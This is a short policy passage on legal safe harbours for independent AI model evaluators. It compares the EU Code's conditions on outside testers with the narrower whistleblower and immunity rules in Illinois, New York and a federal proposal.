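The EU Code contains a limited safe harbour. Signatories may not take "legal or technical retaliation" against outside evaluators for testing a released model or publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must not:

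- deliberately disrupt the service without permission
- deliberately access or misuse sensitive user data unlawfully
- deliberately use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public
- use their findings to threaten anyone
- ignore the developer's published procedure for disclosing flaws

These conditions are reasonable, and the university team that measured how much N1 helps with phishing could meet all of them. But the promise appears alongside the rules for evaluators whom the developer has selected to receive free access, so the Code doesn't clearly protect someone who was rejected or never applied. Signatories must publish their selection criteria, so outsiders can at least apply.

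The American state laws give uninvited researchers less protection. Illinois protects whistleblowers, but only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out a professor with an ordinary account. New York's final act has no whistleblower protections, as MultiState notes. The proposed federal immunity is for licensed organisations. Uninvited researchers therefore mostly either rely on each developer's own policy or test models, such as StarCoder, that they can download and run themselves.
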